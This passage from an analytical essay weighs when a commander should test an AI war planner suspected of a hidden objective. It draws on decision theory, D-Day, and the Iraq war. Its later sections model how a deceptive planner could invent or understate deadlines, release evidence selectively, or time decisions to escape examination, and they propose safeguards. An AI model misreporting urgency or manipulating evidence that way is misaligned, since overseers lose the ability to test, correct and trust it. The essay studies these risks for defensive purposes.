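| 5% | 20.5% | 4 days |
| 8% | 41.1% | 10 days |
| 10% | 55.6% | 15 days |
| 12% | 45.5% | 11 days |
| 15% | 29.4% | 6 days |
| 20% | 0% | None |

At 10%, the commander can give up over half the gain to learn more. At 2%, even a one-day test costs too much.

### Enemy attacks, leaks and continuing harm

Some losses from delay do not depend on the size of the gain. Suppose waiting reduces the gain by only 10%, so that waiting is worth about 59, or 9 more than executing at once. Suppose also that the enemy might attack during the delay, causing a loss of 200, and that taking the port today would prevent the attack. A 4.5% chance of such an attack cancels the benefit of waiting. If the attack would also make the port plan impossible, a chance of about 3.5% is enough.

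The estimate should count only the extra risk that waiting causes. If the enemy is equally likely to attack whether or not the commander takes the port, the risk of attack is no reason to hurry. It becomes a reason to wait if taking the port would provoke an attack elsewhere.

A leak could do as much damage as an attack. If the enemy learned of the plan and prepared a trap, a sound plan might be worth −100 instead of 90. With the other figures unchanged, a 5.5% chance of an undetected leak would cancel the benefit of waiting. Testing can increase this risk, because the people doing it may need to see the plan.

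Continuing harm is easy to count twice. Suppose the enemy is shelling a city from the port, and each day of shelling counts as a loss of 2. If only the AI's plan would stop the shelling, the gain of 100 already includes stopping it, and each day of delay reduces that gain by 2. But if the fallback would stop it too, waiting postpones both plans, and the staff should subtract 2 a day from the value of waiting whichever plan the commander finally uses. In that case, if the delay also reduces the gain by 10%, a four-day test is better than immediate execution by about 1, and a five-day test is worse by about 1.

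### Eisenhower's postponement of D-Day

Delay can also improve a plan. The Allies first agreed to land in France on 1 May 1944. They then moved the date to the end of the month to collect more landing craft and attack on a wider front, but by June further delay had become dangerous.

The landings needed particular tides, moonlight and hours of daylight. According to *Final Preparations for the Invasion*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, only 5, 6 and 7 June were suitable, and the next date with good tides was 19 June. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, chose 5 June. Early on 4 June, forecasters told him the weather would keep the air forces from taking part. He postponed the landings by one day, and convoys already at sea turned back.

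Eisenhower could wait that day because 6 June was also suitable, but a second postponement would probably have delayed the landing until 19 June. On the evening of 4 June, Admiral Bertram Ramsay, the naval commander, warned that if the fleet sailed for a landing on 6 June and then had to turn back, it would need 48 hours before it could try again. The next attempt could then have been no earlier than 8 June, when the tides would no longer have been right.

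*Final Preparations for the Invasion* describes the problems he expected if the invasion waited two more weeks. Accidents were likely as crews unloaded the ships, the Germans might begin launching flying bombs, the troops might not regain their readiness, and the weather might be no better. *The Decision*, a chapter of a book on D-Day, adds that the convoys could turn back only once before they had to refuel, and that German aircraft would be much more likely to see them. General Frederick Morgan, who had led the early planning, thought that giving the Germans even 48 hours' warning would seriously reduce the chance of success. Rives (2014), in *OK, We'll Go*, points out that delay would also have left less good summer weather for the campaign after the landings.

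The forecast that evening predicted a break in the weather of about 36 hours, but this was not certain. The Met Office's *How our weather advice influenced D-Day and Operation Overlord* explains that the British and American forecasters used different methods and often disagreed. Conditions for 6 June were marginal, but Eisenhower ordered the landings. Physics Today's *James Stagg* records that a major storm struck on 18–20 June, so the next set of dates would have been unusable. Eisenhower could not have known about the storm, but the losses he could foresee from waiting were already a strong reason to go.

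For Eisenhower, the loss from waiting rose in steps. The first day's delay did little harm, but another postponement could have meant waiting two weeks. An average daily rate would have hidden this. If the AI's plan for the port would work equally well until Wednesday and not at all afterwards, testing it first would leave the commander 17.5 better off than executing at once if the test ended on Tuesday, but 50 worse off if it ended on Thursday. The staff should therefore find out the last date on which each part of the plan will work before estimating any percentages.

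Eisenhower also learned more just by waiting, because new weather reports came in each day. A commander who waits a day will learn nothing about an AI's motives unless examiners use that day to study the AI.

### When irreversibility favours acting

In Arrow and Fisher's model, only development is irreversible. A commander who waits may lose the port for good, so acting and waiting are both partly irreversible.

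Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider a government that can pay to reduce emissions of a pollutant that decays slowly. The government has a reason to wait because it cannot recover money spent on equipment such as scrubbers, but while it waits, pollution builds up that it cannot quickly remove. Saphores and Carr conclude that irreversibility alone does not determine when the government should act.

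They also find that greater uncertainty can favour acting. In their model, damage rises faster than pollution does, so large unpredictable swings in pollution increase the average damage. When the uncertainty is large enough, the government should cut emissions immediately. A commander who has very little idea what the enemy will do next week may have a similar reason to attack today, if the worst possibilities would do much more harm than the best ones would do good.

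In other cases, Saphores and Carr find that the government should act now or never. If pollution is falling on its own and its future path is known, waiting makes the investment less useful without making it cheaper. The port plan is similar when nobody can test the AI, because the gain shrinks during the wait and the commander learns nothing.

### Rivals who may move first

Waiting is worth most when nobody else can take the opportunity. Smit and Trigeorgis's *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments* gives the example of a factory that costs 80 to build. Its expected income is worth 100 today, so building now gains 20. Next year the income will be worth either 180 or 60. A firm with a patent can wait and build only if the income is worth 180, and that right is worth 37 today after adjusting for interest and risk.

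Suppose two firms can build the factory. If both wait, they share the 37 and get 18.5 each. If only one builds now, it takes the whole 20 and the other gets nothing. If both build now, they get 10 each. Each firm does better by building now, whatever the other does, so both build and get 10, although each would have got 18.5 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, calculates how much value such a race can destroy. Her example is a pair of research projects that could lead to a patent. The opportunity to invest in them is worth 40 to a single firm that holds both, but only 12 in total to two rivals, because one of them invests early to get ahead. The rivals' total falls to 5 and then to 1 as research succeeds faster, because faster success gives the first firm a bigger advantage.

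But rivals do not always rush. When Weeds makes the value of the patent more uncertain, both rivals wait, so the opportunity is worth almost as much to them (47) as to a single firm (51). She compares them to long-distance runners who stay together for most of a race because each knows the others would speed up if one broke away. Rivals are more likely to rush when the first to act keeps its advantage for a long time and the other cannot respond quickly.

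Armies can face the same pressure. Suppose the port were neutral and the enemy might seize it during the test, leaving the commander with only the fallback. At a credence of 5%, waiting is barely better than executing at once, so a less than 1% chance of the enemy getting there first is enough to make waiting a mistake. At 8%, waiting is worth 37.4 and executing at once is worth 20, so the commander should wait unless that chance is above about 47%. The risk of losing the port is therefore a stronger reason to hurry when the choice was already close than when there is much to learn about the AI.

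If the enemy also has a plan that its own AI cannot explain, each side may skip its tests for fear that the other will. Both could be better off if they agreed to wait, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping the agreement.

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes two reasons for attacking early. A government attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the enemy to grow stronger and would rather fight sooner than later. In both cases, the study says the government should consider how certain the threat is and how much it would gain by attacking first.

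That gain depends on political as well as military results. Israel attacked Egypt pre-emptively in 1967 but chose not to in October 1973, because it expected the political harm to outweigh the considerable military advantage of going first. A staff that considers only military results may therefore overestimate what is lost by waiting. RAND also notes that pre-emptive attacks are rare, which is a reason to ask for good evidence before judging that the enemy is likely to launch one.

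### What it cost to contain Iraq

In a long confrontation, the losses from waiting may be mostly money and continuing harm. *War in Iraq versus Containment* (Davis, Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimated both for the years before the 2003 invasion. The main alternative to war was containment, which combined sanctions and weapons inspections with no-fly zones and naval patrols. It occupied about 28,000 American troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft. The economists estimated the cost of these forces in two ways, got $11.3 billion and $17.8 billion a year, and used $14.5 billion.

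The total depends on how long containment would have lasted. One of their scenarios assumes a 3% chance each year that the Iraqi regime would peacefully become harmless. At an interest rate of 2%, the value today of all the future costs is then:

$14.5 billion ÷ (0.03 + 0.02) = $290 billion

This agrees with their estimate of nearly $300 billion. When they added the chance that containment would lead to costly threats, a later war, or a major terrorist attack, the estimates ran from $350 billion to $700 billion. Pre-invasion views of how a war would go implied that it would cost $100 billion to $870 billion, so it was hard to say which policy was cheaper.

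Davis and colleagues also estimated that under containment, the regime's violence and other policies would have kept causing 10,000 to 30,000 premature Iraqi deaths a year. They concluded that more Iraqis would probably have died under containment than from war. They thought the main reason to doubt this was that Iraq might fall into a long civil war, and sectarian fighting did grow much worse in the year their paper appeared.

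They were right that critics of a war can overlook what is lost by waiting. But they left out several effects that could change the comparison, including the war's influence on oil prices, the spread of weapons, other hostile governments and America's relations with its allies. They also did not consider whether a different form of containment could have done less harm to Iraqis.

Their $300 billion total is also the wrong figure for a short delay, because it is the cost of containing Iraq until its regime changed. Giving weapons inspectors six more months would have cost about $7 billion and, by the economists' estimate, led to 5,000 to 15,000 Iraqi deaths. The government would also have had to pay to keep an invasion force ready, since the $14.5 billion covers only the forces in place before the build-up. These losses are serious, but they should be weighed against what the inspectors might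 have learned in that time. Davis and colleagues did not need to consider this, because their main comparison did not depend on whether Iraq had large stocks of banned weapons.

At the port, the staff should likewise count what would be lost while waiting for the examiners' report. The losses from never taking the port are one reason not to reject the plan, but a four-day test may cause only a small part of them.

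### Preventive war on uncertain evidence

The American government also believed that Iraq would become more dangerous with time. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that it invaded mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Iraq would have been much harder to deter or defeat with nuclear weapons, while the 1991 Gulf War suggested that defeating it before it had them would be fairly easy.

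In their theory, a government with perfect information has no need to fight a preventive war. It can threaten to attack as soon as a rival begins to build a dangerous weapon, and the rival, knowing it would be caught, does not begin. If the government might miss the programme, the threat is less effective. War becomes more likely as the information gets worse and as the feared change in power grows relative to the losses expected from fighting. This helps explain why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea, which really had a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could have done great damage with its conventional forces, and nuclear weapons would have changed the balance less because the United States already had few good options against it.

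The feared change in power was not happening in Iraq, which turned out to have no such weapons and no consistent programme to make them. Debs and Monteiro connect the decision to invade with the "one percent doctrine", the idea, attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, that the government should treat an unlikely disaster as certain.

That doctrine gives absurd results when applied to the port. If there is a 1% chance that delay will lead to an enemy attack and a loss of 200, the staff should subtract 2 from the value of waiting. Under the doctrine, it would treat the attack as certain and subtract 200, and no test could be worth the delay. But if it treated the 5% chance of a hidden objective as certain, it would reject the AI's plan outright. The doctrine can therefore support either acting without a test or rejecting the plan, depending on which danger the staff thinks of first.

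The political scientist David Lake argues that the Iraq war cannot be explained without taking decision-makers' biases into account. As Debs and Monteiro summarise his argument, American leaders did not seek the best information about the losses a war would bring, and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. They reply that the remaining uncertainty was real and the inspections were inconclusive. If Lake is right, staff who already favour an attack may unintentionally exaggerate what would be lost by waiting. A commander can reduce that risk by asking officers who did not work on the plan to make a separate estimate.

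The inspections also show that waiting can be useless when the standard of proof is impossible to meet. The United States demanded incontrovertible evidence that Iraq had disarmed, which the inspectors could not provide. Examiners cannot prove that an AI has no hidden objective either, so a commander who requires that proof has no reason to wait for their report.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

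The Department of War (2026) argued forcefully for speed in its January AI strategy, a memorandum in which the secretary told senior leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define "imperfect alignment". A hidden objective would be one form of it, but the term could also include an AI that refuses legitimate requests, since the secretary also objects to limits that AI companies place on lawful military uses.

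The sentence is about how quickly the department should adopt AI. It comes in a passage that calls military AI a race and orders officials to measure how fast they deploy it. It does not tell commanders to execute any particular plan without checking it, and they would still have legal duties to verify targets.

The case for adopting AI quickly is a good one. Slow adoption could weaken every operation, whereas testing one planner may delay only a single operation. Soldiers who start using a system early have more time to find its faults in exercises and to learn when not to rely on it. An enemy with better planning tools could act before a slower staff had drafted a plan. But the memorandum does not estimate these benefits or the risk from imperfect alignment, so readers cannot tell how large either would have to be to change the conclusion.

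In the port case, acting quickly is better than waiting at a credence of 2% but worse at 8%, so a general preference for speed cannot replace an estimate of the risk from the particular AI.

Adopting an AI quickly can also make it harder to justify carrying out its plans quickly. Besides setting the 30-day deadline for new models, the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department wants to remove obstacles. If examiners have too little time to study a model in peacetime, they will have to do more of that work after a plan arrives, when each day of waiting may do harm. An army that spends longer examining an AI before adopting it could be better placed to act on its plans at once.

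### An enemy who expects the commander to wait

An enemy that knows a commander always tests AI plans for four days can take advantage of the delay. It could seize a port at the start of a crisis and fortify it before the examiners report. It could also make the delay seem less harmful than it is by leaving the port weakly defended at first, while keeping reinforcements close enough to arrive on the third day.

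A subtler method is to create false doubts about the AI. Suppose the real evidence supports a credence of 3%. Executing at once is worth 70, and waiting for the test is worth 59. If the enemy plants forged records that raise the commander's credence to 8%, the commander will wait and lose 11 on average. If the forgeries raise it to 20%, the commander will reject the plan and lose 70. This may take the enemy far fewer resources than defending the port, so examiners need to check the source of evidence against the AI as carefully as they check evidence in its favour.

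A commander with a reputation for waiting may risk less by waiting than one known to act suddenly, because an enemy that does not expect a surprise attack has less reason to strike first. This helps only if the enemy believes that the commander will wait and does not see the pause as an opportunity to attack.

The commander can make the habit harder to exploit by testing the AI before a crisis, keeping secret when new plans arrive, varying the length of the tests, and sometimes executing a plan without a test. At a credence of 5%, skipping the test loses only 0.4 on average, so the commander can be unpredictable with little loss. At 10%, the average loss is 28.8, so the commander should usually test the plan even if the enemy can predict this.

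## When the planner also advises on timing

Somebody has to estimate how long the opportunity at the port will last, and the best-informed adviser may be the AI that wrote the plan. It can read every report on the enemy's defences. The staff may also have no other way to identify which defences matter, since if they cannot follow the plan, they may not be able to tell whether a new minefield would ruin it or make no difference. But if the commander accepts the AI's deadline, the AI's own estimate limits how long people can spend examining its plan.

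### False urgency and false calm

A planner with a hidden objective gains from false urgency if it might fail the test. The chance that its plan is carried out is 40% if the commander waits for the test and 100% if the commander orders it immediately. To get an immediate order, the planner only has to overstate the harm a delay would do.

Suppose a delay would really cost 10% of the gain, but the planner reports 30%. With a credence of 5%, the value of waiting is:

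With the true cost: 85.5 × 0.9 − 18 = 58.95

With the reported cost: 85.5 × 0.7 − 18 = 41.85

Executing at once is worth 50, so the commander attacks even though waiting was worth about 59. If the planner is sound, the commander gains 19 by skipping the test. If it has a hidden objective, the commander loses 540 more on average, because the test would have stopped the plan three times in five.

The planner has to tell a bigger lie when the commander is more suspicious. At a credence of 5%, it is enough to claim that delay would destroy 21% of the gain, but at 10% the planner would have to claim well over half.

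The planner's report is also evidence about the planner. Suppose a planner with a hidden objective is twice as likely as a sound one to report a 30% loss from waiting. By Bayes' rule, the report then raises the commander's credence that the planner has a hidden objective from 5% to about 9.5%. At 9.5%, the expected value of executing is about 5 and that of waiting is about 23, even if the 30% figure is accurate. Waiting becomes the better choice once a planner with a hidden objective is about 1.3 times as likely as a sound one to make such a report.

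This suspicion can do harm, because real emergencies happen in war. If bad planners were more than about 3.3 times as likely as sound ones to report a 30% loss from waiting, the commander should drop the plan altogether. The commander would then cancel a sound planner's operation because the planner had reported a real deadline.

A planner might also gain by understating the urgency. Its objective might require the port to stay under enemy control, or it might need a few more days to copy data from the army's network. A planner that can recognise tests may even benefit from one, since passing would make the commander trust it more. If the real loss from delay is 30% and the planner reports 10%, the commander waits and gets about 42 instead of 50. A planner could also combine the two lies by reporting no hurry until Wednesday and then, once it is too late to start a test, announcing that the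 attack must begin on Thursday.

When a planner wrongly advises that waiting is safe, the mistake is easier to discover afterwards than when it wrongly advises that the attack is urgent. If the enemy fortifies the port during the wait, everyone can see that the advice was wrong, but if the commander attacks early, nobody finds out whether the port would still have been open a week later.

### An adviser who wants to act early or late

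Companies face a milder version of this problem. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) describes an oil firm where head office and a regional manager can both see the oil price, X, which moves at random, but only the manager knows how much oil a well holds, θ, which economists call its type. Drilling costs I and cannot be undone.

When the firm drills, head office receives θX − I and the manager receives θX − I + b, where b is the manager's bias. The manager wants to drill earlier than head office would if b is positive, perhaps to run a bigger operation, and later if b is negative. Head office knows b but not θ. The manager can recommend drilling or waiting at any time but cannot prove anything, and head office makes the decision.

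If head office knew θ, it would drill when the price first reached its own threshold. A manager in charge of the decision would use a different one:

Head office's threshold = β/(β − 1) × I/θ

Manager's threshold = β/(β − 1) × (I − b)/θ

β depends on how fast the price tends to grow, how much it fluctuates and how heavily the firm discounts the future. Growth of 2% a year, volatility of 20% and a discount rate of 8% make β equal to 2. Each side then waits until the oil is worth twice its own drilling cost.

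With β = 2, a cost of 1, a type of 0.5 and a bias of 0.25, the manager wants to drill when the price reaches 2 × 0.75/0.5 = 3, but head office prefers to wait until it reaches 2 × 1/0.5 = 4. At a price of 3, drilling gives head office 0.5, while waiting for 4 is worth about 0.56 after discounting. The manager gets 0.75 by drilling at 3 and only about 0.70 by waiting.

### Why head office can follow a slow adviser

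If the manager instead has a bias of −0.25, he or she prefers to drill at a price of 5. When the manager recommends drilling, head office can work out that the type is 0.5 and that it should have drilled at 4. It drills anyway, because it cannot go back and waiting longer would only make things worse. The manager can expect this and so has no reason to misstate the type. Head office loses about 4% of the well's value through the delay but learns what the manager knows.

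Head office cannot believe a hasty manager in the same way. If a recommendation at a price of 3 revealed that the type was 0.5, head office would wait for the price to reach 4. The manager would foresee this and exaggerate the well's quality to get an earlier start. Head office would know that too, so it could not simply believe the advice.

The manager can still convey some information. If the type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the most informative arrangement has the manager recommend drilling at 3 for every type between one third and 1. Head office then learns only that the type is in this range, which has an average of two thirds. The right price for a well of that average quality is 3, so head office drills. This is too early if the type is 0.5 and too late if the type is 1, when it should have started at 2. The manager's haste therefore makes decisions badly informed,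 but not early on average.

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko's *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations* also proves that a hasty adviser reveals less when the future is more uncertain. Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable to head office, which widens its disagreement with the adviser. A hasty adviser's advice is therefore least informative when the decision-maker has most to gain from waiting.

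### When it helps to let the adviser decide

Head office could also let the manager decide. The decision would then use everything the manager knows, but head office would have to accept the manager's preferred timing. The formulas in the online appendix give the values below for β = 2, a cost of 1 and types spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each value is head office's payoff as a share of what it would get if it knew the type. With no advice, it would get 75%.

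| Size of bias | Hasty adviser, head office decides | Hasty adviser decides | Slow adviser, head office decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 56% | 92% |

Delegating to a hasty adviser is better than asking for advice if the bias is below 0.2, a fifth of the cost of drilling. Above that, the harm from starting early outweighs the benefit of the extra information. Delegating to a slow adviser is never better than asking, because head office would follow the advice anyway.

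Head office can do even better by choosing when to delegate. With a hasty bias of 0.25, head office should keep the decision until the price reaches 2.5 and then delegate it. This prevents the worst early starts and raises head office's share to 96%.

### How well the model fits an AI planner

The model assumes that head office knows the adviser's bias, that the bias is modest, and that the two sides disagree only about timing. A hidden objective could violate all three assumptions.

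A commander may not even know whether the planner is biased toward attacking too early or too late. A simpler example in the 2016 article's appendix, restated here in days, shows why this matters. The best day to attack lies between day 8 and day 16, and the harm from missing it grows with the square of the number of days by which the attack is early or late. If the adviser is known to favor attacking a day too late, the commander can attack as soon as the adviser recommends it. If the adviser is known to favor attacking a day too early and recommends day 12, the commander should wait until day 13.

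Suppose instead that the commander thinks the adviser is equally likely to be hasty or slow. A recommendation on day 12 then means that the best day was 11, if the adviser is slow, or will be 13, if it is hasty. Attacking at once misses by one day in either case, for a harm of 1. Waiting a day is either exactly right, for a harm of 0, or two days late, for a harm of 4, so the average harm is 2. The commander therefore attacks at once, even when the adviser is hasty, because it might have been slow.

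The bias could also be large enough to make the advice useless. If b is at least the full cost of drilling, the manager would want to drill immediately whatever the well held, so a recommendation to drill would give no information about the well. Similarly, a planner that would gain control of the army's supplies might want the attack to begin whether or not the port was worth taking.

The assumption that the planner and the commander disagree only about timing is the hardest to defend. The oil manager and head office both profit from a good well, whereas a planner with a hidden objective may want a result that the commander would not accept on any date. Even if the commander knew that the planner preferred delay, its advice to attack would be evidence only that the time was right, not that the plan was safe. The result about delegation also does not apply here, because it depends on a small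 bias, and the loss at the port is nine times the gain.

The model is still useful for thinking about incentives. The staff can look at what the planner would gain when the operation starts. If the plan gives the planner control of the supply network at that point, the staff should expect a bias towards haste and check any claim of urgency closely. If the army intends to replace the AI as soon as the port falls, a planner that wanted to stay in use would have a reason to delay, so its advice to hurry would be more believable.

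### Evidence that the adviser controls

An adviser may be able to supply evidence rather than just advice. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies an adviser who chooses which tests to run and when, but must disclose every result. In one example, a drug company wants its regulator to postpone a recall. The company cannot fake a trial, but it can design one that is unlikely to reveal much.

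If such an adviser is only slightly biased towards delay, it reveals everything, but late, and the decision-maker benefits. If the bias is large, the adviser releases information a little at a time, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting". Whenever the decision-maker is about to act, a new test either shows that acting is right or casts just enough doubt to make waiting acceptable. The decision-maker is on average no better off than with no adviser. A planner strongly biased towards delay could do the same with a series of inconclusive reports about the port.

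An adviser who wants a quick decision, by contrast, discloses everything immediately in the outcome that Orlov and colleagues describe. It would like to release good news to speed up the decision, but the decision-maker expects this and waits for the news, which gives the adviser a reason to release it sooner. In Grenadier and colleagues' model, nobody can verify what the adviser says, so an adviser who wants a quick decision reveals only part of what it knows.

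When the planner sets a deadline, a commander should ask for the photographs and intercepted messages it is based on, along with a record of everything else the planner examined. Without that record, the planner could show the three reports that suggest urgency and leave out thirty that do not. Asking for the evidence also fails as a safeguard if the planner can alter the reports or choose what the satellites photograph.

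An adviser can mislead a commander even with complete and honest evidence by choosing when the commander must decide. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025) analyse an adviser who can blur the evidence and choose when to stop supplying it. Under their assumptions, the adviser does best by leaving the evidence clear and choosing only when to stop.

Suppose the commander thinks there is a 40% chance that enemy reinforcements are coming, and will attack if that rises to 80%. The planner passes on every report, and asks for a decision as soon as the commander's estimate reaches 80%. If the planner can wait indefinitely, the commander will attack half the time, although reinforcements are coming in only 40% of cases. In one in five of those attacks, no reinforcements were coming. The commander can prevent this by fixing the time of the decision before the reports arrive.

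An adviser who wants delay may not need to promise a schedule of future reports. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) describes conditions in which the adviser can do just as well by choosing what to reveal at each stage, although only recommending a longer wait may not be enough. A steady supply of interesting partial findings therefore does not prove that the planner is helping the commander decide.

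### Pressure in the wording

Urgent language can affect people even when the facts stay the same. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people neutral and manipulative replies from language models and scored each person's reaction from 0 to 1, combining compliance, trust and emotion. Replies that used scarcity, fear or time pressure scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.22 for neutral ones. Appeals to authority scored slightly higher, at 0.58. The participants were not officers making real decisions, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a headquarters.

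Counting urgent phrases would be a poor safeguard. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to change their views on policy, finance or health. The studies measured several manipulative tactics, including false urgency, and how often the model used them did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A planner could state a false deadline calmly, as a single number in a table, so the staff should check the number as well as the tone.

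### Independent estimates of the deadline

The most useful check on the planner's estimate is a separate estimate by people who have not seen it. Officers who have read the planner's "30%" may adjust that figure slightly instead of working out their own. The people making the separate estimate also need independent information. If the same AI filters their satellite images and summarises their intercepts, they will only repeat its conclusions.

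The two estimates will often differ, but the difference matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose the commander's credence in a hidden objective is 5%. If the staff estimates 10% and the planner 15%, both figures are below the limit of 20.5%, so the commander should wait. If the planner instead reports 30%, the commander should attack at once only if that figure is more than about 52% likely to be right, assuming the staff's figure is correct if the planner's is not. This also assumes that the planner's report has not raised the commander's credence in a hidden objective, since a higher credence would strengthen the case for waiting.

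A second AI could make the estimate faster, but it might be fooled in ways that people would not expect. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested whether sales language could persuade language models to recommend an unknown brand over an established one with the same specifications. Invented evidence, such as a fictitious clinical trial or customer testimonials, worked 50–73% of the time, compared with about 10–13% for pressure such as a warning of limited stock. The second AI might therefore ignore an instruction to hurry but believe an invented intelligence report, so it needs access to the original data.

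The checking AI should also make its estimate without seeing the planner's deadline, because it may recommend an attack only because it is told time is short. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median peak for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 in both. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, and both models are now old.

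Independent information can also improve the planner's own advice. Grenadier and colleagues consider an adviser who prefers delay and whose employer might learn the truth from another source at any moment. That possibility reduces what the adviser gains by holding back, so the adviser speaks sooner, though still later than the employer would like. A commander who keeps a separate watch on the port may therefore get earlier warnings from a planner that prefers delay.

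The staff can also compare the planner's past deadlines with what happened. The most informative cases are when the commander waited anyway or dropped the plan, because they show whether the opportunity closed when the planner said it would. A good record is weaker evidence if the planner might be saving a false deadline for an important operation.

The commander can make false deadlines harder to design by not telling the planner how long the test will take or how large a loss from delay would rule it out. A planner told that the limit is 20.5% can report 21%, which looks much less suspicious than 30%.

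Changing the plan can also reduce the AI planner's reason to lie. If the attack would give the planner control of the supply network on the first day, the commander can postpone that handover until the examiners have finished, regardless of when the attack begins. A planner that wanted the network would then gain nothing by rushing the attack. This works only for objectives that the staff has thought of.

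## Carrying out part of the plan first

Many plans can be divided, though so far the commander has had to order the port plan whole or not at all. The force can take some steps today and leave the rest until examiners have reported on the AI. It then secures part of the gain early without yet taking on most of the danger.

### Dividing the port plan

Suppose the plan begins with capturing an island at the mouth of the harbour. Holding it would let the commander's ships block the port, which would achieve 30% of the plan's gain even if the army went no further. The army can take the island using its own supply system and could later withdraw, so a hidden objective could cause only 5% of the possible damage at this stage. Only later would the army attack the port and hand over supplies and communications to systems that the AI runs.

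Taking the island today is worth:

0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 45 = 28.5 − 2.25 = 26.25

The other 70% of the gain shrinks by a fifth during the delay, to 56, and the remaining loss is 855. If the commander orders the rest only when the 60% test clears the planner, it adds:

0.855 × 56 − 0.020 × 855 = 47.88 − 17.1 = 30.78

The total is about 57, compared with 50 for executing the whole plan now and 50.4 for holding everything back until the test.

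If the test reveals nothing, the rest of the plan is still worth slightly more than the fallback, so the commander goes ahead with it:

0.95 × 56 − 0.05 × 855 = 53.2 − 42.75 = 10.45

The total is then about 37, which is 13 less than executing everything at once but 6 more than holding everything back for a useless test. Dividing the plan also makes a weaker test worth having. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, dividing the plan is better than immediate execution if the test catches at least about 44% of bad planners, compared with 59% for holding everything back.

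Dividing the plan helps here because the gain and the danger lie in different parts of it. If the first stage had half of each, the divided plan would be worth 50.2, midway between acting and waiting. The staff can apply the same reasoning to any step that works on its own. At a credence of 5%, a step with a share g of the gain and a share l of the loss is worth 95g − 45l today and 68.4g − 18l after the test. It belongs in the first stage if 26.6g is more than 27l, which is roughly when its share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss. The island easily meets this condition, but the handover of the supply system does not.

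| Credence | Execute all now | Wait for the test | Take the island, then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 63.4 | 71.1 |
| 5% | 50 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| 8% | 20 | 37.4 | 43.0 |
| 12% | −20 | 20.2 | 24.3 |
| 15% | −50 | 7.2 | 18.8 |
| 20% | −100 | 0 | 15.0 |

Taking the island first becomes the best choice at a credence of about 3.7%. Above about 12.8%, the commander should take the island and stop there, even if the AI passes its test, because the rest of the plan has most of the danger and a reduced gain. Taking only the island is better than the fallback up to a credence of 40%, if the staff is right that a hidden objective could do little damage there.

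### Decision points and the latest useful time

Armed forces already divide plans in this way, mainly because they cannot predict what the enemy will do. NATO's doctrine distinguishes branches, which are contingency options within a phase of an operation, from sequels, which are options for the next phase. The staff links both to decision points and works out the earliest and latest times at which the commander must decide.

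The staff can write the conditions in a table with "if" on one side and "then" on the other. In NATO's example, the staff recommends moving forces to a reserve supply base if the main base has been under a high threat of ground attack for more than two weeks, the reserve base is ready, local forces can guard it, and the commander has the authority to order the move.

American planners also set a latest time at which each item of information is useful. *Making Good Decisions on Time* (From the Green Notebook, 2022) advises staffs to wargame a plan until it fails, because the failures show what the commander will need to know and when. The deadline for each item must leave the force time to act on it. If the assault on the port must begin at dawn on Friday and the force needs a day to act on an order, even a good report that reaches the commander at noon on Thursday is too late.

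*Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide from the Pentagon's joint training staff (Joint Staff J7), tells headquarters to settle these requirements during planning rather than in the operations centre after fighting begins. It divides them into questions about the enemy and the surroundings, and questions about friendly forces. Joint doctrine pays little attention to the friendly side, according to an NDU Press article (2024), although facts about an enemy are of little use to a commander who does not know which forces are available to respond.

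The AI's motives don't fit neatly into this scheme. The planner belongs to the commander's own side, but staffs usually monitor their own side for readiness, not for hidden objectives. Joint Staff J7 describes how a NATO-led headquarters in Afghanistan added a category in 2010 for information about the host country. A commander who did the same for the AI planner would make somebody responsible for answering questions about its motives on time.

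For the port, the order for the first stage could allow the assault only if the examiners have cleared the planner, the garrison is no larger than expected and the fallback is still usable. It could also list events that stop the operation at once, such as the AI gaining access that the first stage does not require. People should write these conditions, because a planner with a hidden objective would propose conditions it expected to meet.

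The order also has to cover what happens if the report doesn't arrive on time. If the delay is unrelated to the AI, the credence does not change. The commander should then go ahead at a credence of 5%, where the rest of the plan is worth about 10, but stop at 8%, where it is worth −17. If the AI could have caused the delay, perhaps by withholding records from the examiners, the missing report is a reason for suspicion.

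Some of these decisions will be less clear-cut than they look in the table. Joint Staff J7 warns that at the level of a whole campaign, planning for branches often doesn't produce precise decision points, and that the information behind major decisions tends to come from broad assessments and conversations. A commander may have to judge the examiners' findings in the same way. But the vaguer the condition, the more easily a headquarters that wants the port can decide that the planner has met it.

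### When only action provides the information

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the government learns more about the land in the second period whether or not it has developed any. In 1984 the economist A. M. Freeman pointed out that sometimes the government can learn what development is worth only by developing some of the land. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985). They called this kind of learning "dependent" and the kind in Arrow and Fisher's model "independent", and agreed that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

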